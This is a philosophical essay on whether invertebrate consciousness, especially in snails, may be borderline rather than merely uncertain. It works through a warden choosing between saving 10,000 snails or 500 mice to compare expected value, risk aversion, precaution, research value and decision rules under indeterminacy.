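A creature has moral status if it matters for its own sake. On a common view, snails have it only if they are conscious. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch 2022) defends the weaker principle that if a creature experiences what helps or harms it, for instance as pain, its interests deserve higher priority than those of a creature that behaves similarly but has no experience. On either view, anyone deciding how to treat snails has a reason to ask whether they are conscious. If the answer falls between "yes" and "no", what they should do depends on whether it reflects doubt or a borderline case.

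### Ten thousand snails

Suppose a warden can save either 10,000 snails or 500 mice from a painful death. For simplicity, assume mice are determinately conscious and a conscious snail would matter as much as a mouse.

On the epistemic reading, the warden might have a credence of 0.1 that snails are conscious. These snails all belong to one species, so we can assume that either all 10,000 are conscious or none are. The expected number of conscious snails is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. That is more than 500, so a warden who maximises expected value will save the snails, even though there is a 90% chance that this achieves nothing. The risk is this high because the snails are either all conscious or all not. If each snail had its own independent 10% chance of being conscious, the number of conscious snails would almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100.

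Now suppose each snail determinately has a tenth of a mouse's moral weight, perhaps because its pain is much fainter. The total is again equivalent to 1,000 mice, but this time it is certain.

If each snail is a borderline case, neither calculation clearly applies. There may be no hidden answer for the warden to bet on, and the snails don't determinately have a faint pain that she could count as a tenth of a mouse's. If speakers have left the boundary of "conscious" undecided, some acceptable ways of drawing it include all 10,000 snails and others include none, but no acceptable way includes exactly 1,000.

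### Attitudes to risk

Someone who dislikes risk may reject expected value as a guide. *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (Clatterbuck, 2023) shows that different kinds of risk aversion lead to different choices.

Some people mainly want to avoid the worst outcome, which here is that the warden saves the mice while 10,000 conscious snails die in pain. One formula for this caution starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the improvement a better outcome would bring, multiplied by the *square* of its probability. If each painful death counts as −1, saving the mice scores −10,000 + 0.9² × 10,000 = −1,900. Saving the snails scores −500, because the mice certainly die. Without the squaring, saving the mice would score −1,000 and saving the snails would still score −500, so this caution strengthens the case for saving the snails.

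Other people mainly want to avoid achieving nothing. If we square the probability of doing good instead, saving the snails scores 0.1² × 10,000 = 100 and saving the mice scores 500, so this kind of caution favours the mice. Clatterbuck finds the same split when comparing helping 100 million farmed shrimp with helping 1,000 humans. People may also be reluctant to act on a probability as poorly supported as the 0.1, which could lead them to help the mice or pay for more research.

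These attitudes make no difference if each snail determinately has a tenth of a mouse's weight, because saving the snails is then certain to do more good. If the warden knows that the snails are borderline, it is unclear which choice these attitudes support. She can't object that saving them has a 90% chance of being wasted effort, since it may be unsettled whether the effort is wasted.

### Precaution and research

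Precaution usually means protecting animals before anyone has proved they can suffer. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) discusses four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour for judging when invertebrates may warrant protection. The usual case for precaution is that ignoring real suffering would be a terrible mistake. But caution can mean different things, as the snails and mice show, and Zuradzki asks Birch to separate competing forms of risk aversion because they have different policy implications.

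If we knew that snails were borderline, there might be no hidden suffering to overlook, so this case for precaution would not apply as it stands. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* bases precaution instead on the idea that a decent person pays attention to such animals and is cautious about their welfare. This reason doesn't depend on a probability, so it might extend to borderline cases, but it doesn't help the warden choose between saving the snails and saving the mice.

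The value of research also depends on whether there is a fact to find. Suppose a study could establish for certain whether snails are conscious. Without the study, the warden saves the snails, with an expected benefit of 1,000. With it, she has a 10% chance of learning that snails are conscious and saving the 10,000 snails, and a 90% chance of learning that they are not and saving the 500 mice. Her expected benefit is 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 500 = 1,450, so the study is worth as much to her as saving another 450 mice.

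If she knew that each snail had a tenth of a mouse's weight, the study would be useless to her because it could not change her choice. The same seems true if she knew that snails were borderline. Williams (2017) remarks in *Indeterminate Oughts* that wondering and gathering evidence seem out of place once someone knows there is no fact to discover. Birch similarly points out that the hope that science will one day show which animals are conscious depends on there being a determinate answer.

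Nobody knows whether snails are borderline, and research might show that they are determinately conscious or determinately not. Suppose the warden's credence is 0.1 that they are determinately conscious, 0.6 that they are determinately not, and 0.3 that they are borderline. She can't calculate what a study is worth until she has decided what she would do if it showed that they were borderline.

Some research is useful on either reading. Birch describes a 2021 experiment by Crook in which pygmy octopuses groomed the spot where they had been injected with acid, and stopped after a local anaesthetic. They also came to prefer chambers where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid chambers where they had been injured. People can use these results to work out what to spare octopuses if they decide to protect them, even if the results don't show that octopuses are conscious.

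### Can moral status be borderline?

Some people find it hard to accept that it could be unsettled whether a creature matters. This suggests an argument that consciousness is sharp:

1. If it is borderline whether a creature is conscious, it is borderline whether it has moral status.
2. It is never borderline whether a creature has moral status.
3. So it is never borderline whether a creature is conscious.

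Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* examines the philosopher François Kammerer's argument that moral status doesn't depend on consciousness, because consciousness is often indeterminate and moral status is not. So even if moral status is sharp, we would still need a reason to reject borderline cases of consciousness rather than the link between consciousness and moral status.

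The case for step 2 is that moral status guides action. If it were unsettled whether snails have moral status, people would have to settle the matter by convention, which would make their obligations arbitrary. But other obligations seem to have borderline cases. Dung gives the example of someone who ought to donate $10 a month to charity but has no duty to donate a million. One extra cent hardly seems enough to take them from a clear duty to none. Williams imagines that you remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party, and how drunk you were, but it is still borderline whether you promised to vote for her. If you ought to vote for her only if you promised, it is also borderline whether you ought to vote for her.

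Gough (2024) replies in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status* that such questions may have answers we haven't found yet, just as a mountain has a definite height before anyone measures it. Gough adds that if moral concepts are vague, people who believe in objective moral facts have to accept that the world itself is vague. This is a drawback of moral vagueness, but it isn't evidence of an exact number of cents. We know how to measure a mountain, but nobody knows what would reveal the last cent that someone has a duty to give.

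Gough also suggests that consciousness might be sharp because moral status is, since moral status helps to determine which creatures are conscious. But Gough thinks consciousness also has non-moral requirements, perhaps including a point of view on the world. If those requirements have borderline cases, consciousness can have them too, even if moral status is sharp.

Dung adds that moral status would not become sharp if it were based on something other than consciousness, such as having preferences or being rational. If physicalism is true, these are also complicated physical properties with borderline cases. A dualist who thinks consciousness is sharp could reject this argument.

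Step 1 is also open to doubt, because moral status need not follow consciousness exactly. Chalmers holds in *Sentience and Moral Status* that only beings with the capacity for consciousness matter for their own sake. But Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that a being could deserve respect for its autonomy even if nothing was good or bad for it. Gough thinks people in comas have moral status and rainforests may too. If a snail has moral status for a reason other than consciousness, its status can be determinate even if its consciousness is borderline.

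Consciousness may also fail to bring moral status. Birch discusses an imagined animal whose only experience is of slight brightness, and doubts that this would give its interests higher priority. If the first experiences in evolution were like this, there could have been borderline conscious creatures that determinately lacked the moral status that consciousness can bring. This undermines step 1, but it doesn't make moral status sharp, since pain and pleasure might also have had borderline cases when they first evolved.

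### How many animals would be borderline?

Birch distinguishes mild from radical indeterminacy. If consciousness has borderline cases only in the way baldness does, Birch expects few living species to be borderline, because scientific categories that mark real divisions in nature should leave few cases in the middle. If a category left most animals there, scientists would have reason to look for a better one. Dung agrees, and thinks moral theories can accommodate a few borderline cases.

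Kind indeterminacy would be much more disruptive. Birds, fish and octopuses might have a function that consciousness serves in humans without the process that carries it out in the human cortex. If "conscious" could refer equally well to the function or the process, the moral status of a large part of the animal kingdom would be unsettled.

Dung replies that physicalists can avoid this result by denying that zombies are conceivable. They can say that our understanding of "conscious" includes enough about behaviour and function to settle which property the word refers to. Dung prefers this kind of physicalism partly because the alternative conflicts with firm moral beliefs. Birch warns that rejecting a theory of consciousness because it has bleak implications would be wishful thinking. Dung could answer that moral beliefs are also evidence, but they seem to be weak evidence about what a word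 refers to.

### Choosing without a fact

If the warden knows that the snails are borderline, she still has to choose. The table shows what some proposals recommend.

| Proposal | Choice |
|---|---|
| Treat the case as uncertainty, with a credence of 0.1 | Snails, by 1,000 to 500 |
| Weight each snail by how true it is that it is conscious, say 0.5 | Snails, by 5,000 to 500 |
| Permit any choice that some way of drawing the line supports | Either, if her later choices are consistent |
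| Treat borderline creatures exactly like conscious ones | Snails, by 10,000 to 500 |
| Protect borderline creatures, but always put determinately conscious ones first | Mice |
| Protect borderline creatures, but give determinately conscious ones extra weight | Snails, unless a mouse counts more than 20 times as much |

Epistemicists can treat the case as uncertainty because they think there is a hidden fact about the snails. If there is no such fact, it is unclear what the credence of 0.1 is about. Williams also doubts that Williamson's version of epistemicism, on which a vague word's boundary shifts with usage, fits moral words. If another society applied "permissible" to different acts, we would think its members disagreed with us about morality, not that they meant something else by the word.

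Weighting by degrees of truth avoids the need for a hidden fact. Williams illustrates it with a bowerbird that values blue objects and can create either one blue object or two borderline blue ones. If it is true to degree 0.6 that each borderline object is blue, the pair is worth 1.2 blue objects, so the bird should create the pair. At degree 0.4, the pair is worth only 0.8. A different rule counts only objects that are truly blue. Under that rule, the pair is worth nothing if borderline objects are neither truly blue nor truly not blue. A moral rule of this kind would give no weight to snails that are borderline conscious.

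*Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness*, a 2018 conference abstract, considers multiplying how bad a pain-like state would be if it were fully conscious by its degree of consciousness. It questions whether either number makes sense. The numbers are especially doubtful in cases of kind indeterminacy, where no single scale runs from nonconscious to conscious.

Williams also defends a rule that permits anything not determinately wrong. Someone who took no side on whether the snails are conscious could not criticise the warden for either choice. But by choosing, the warden makes up her mind about snails, and she should treat them the same way in future. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, an earlier paper by Williams, describes such choices as capricious when first made but binding afterwards.

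This rule can seem too permissive. Suppose you have promised to bring a bowerbird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The rule permits both, but the spoon is clearly the better choice. Williams answers that bringing the fork would not be determinately wrong, but a good person would choose the spoon because it is a reliable way of keeping the promise.

A more serious objection, from Birch, is that if the moral status of most animals is unsettled, one arbitrary decision could govern how someone treats birds, fish and octopuses for the rest of that person's life. Birch also imagines birds that are as intelligent as humans and have their own word for consciousness. It is unsettled whether that word refers to a function or to a process in bird brains. Following the same rule, the birds could choose the process and treat humans as nonconscious.

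The remaining proposals extend precaution to borderline creatures. One treats them exactly like conscious creatures, which gives no reason to save a determinately conscious creature from torture rather than a borderline one. Birch finds it plausible that the obligation to the determinately conscious creature should come first. Another proposal always puts determinately conscious creatures first, which seems too strong, since the warden would have to save a single mouse rather than any number of snails. If the indeterminacy is radical, this rule also favours animals that happen to share our kind of neurons, and Birch's intelligent birds could use the same rule against us.

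Giving determinately conscious creatures some extra weight is less extreme, but it has the same bias towards our kind of neurons, and nobody knows how much extra weight to give. If a mouse counts ten times as much as a borderline snail, the snails are worth 1,000 mice and the warden should save them. At thirty times as much, the snails are worth about 333 mice, and she should save the mice instead.
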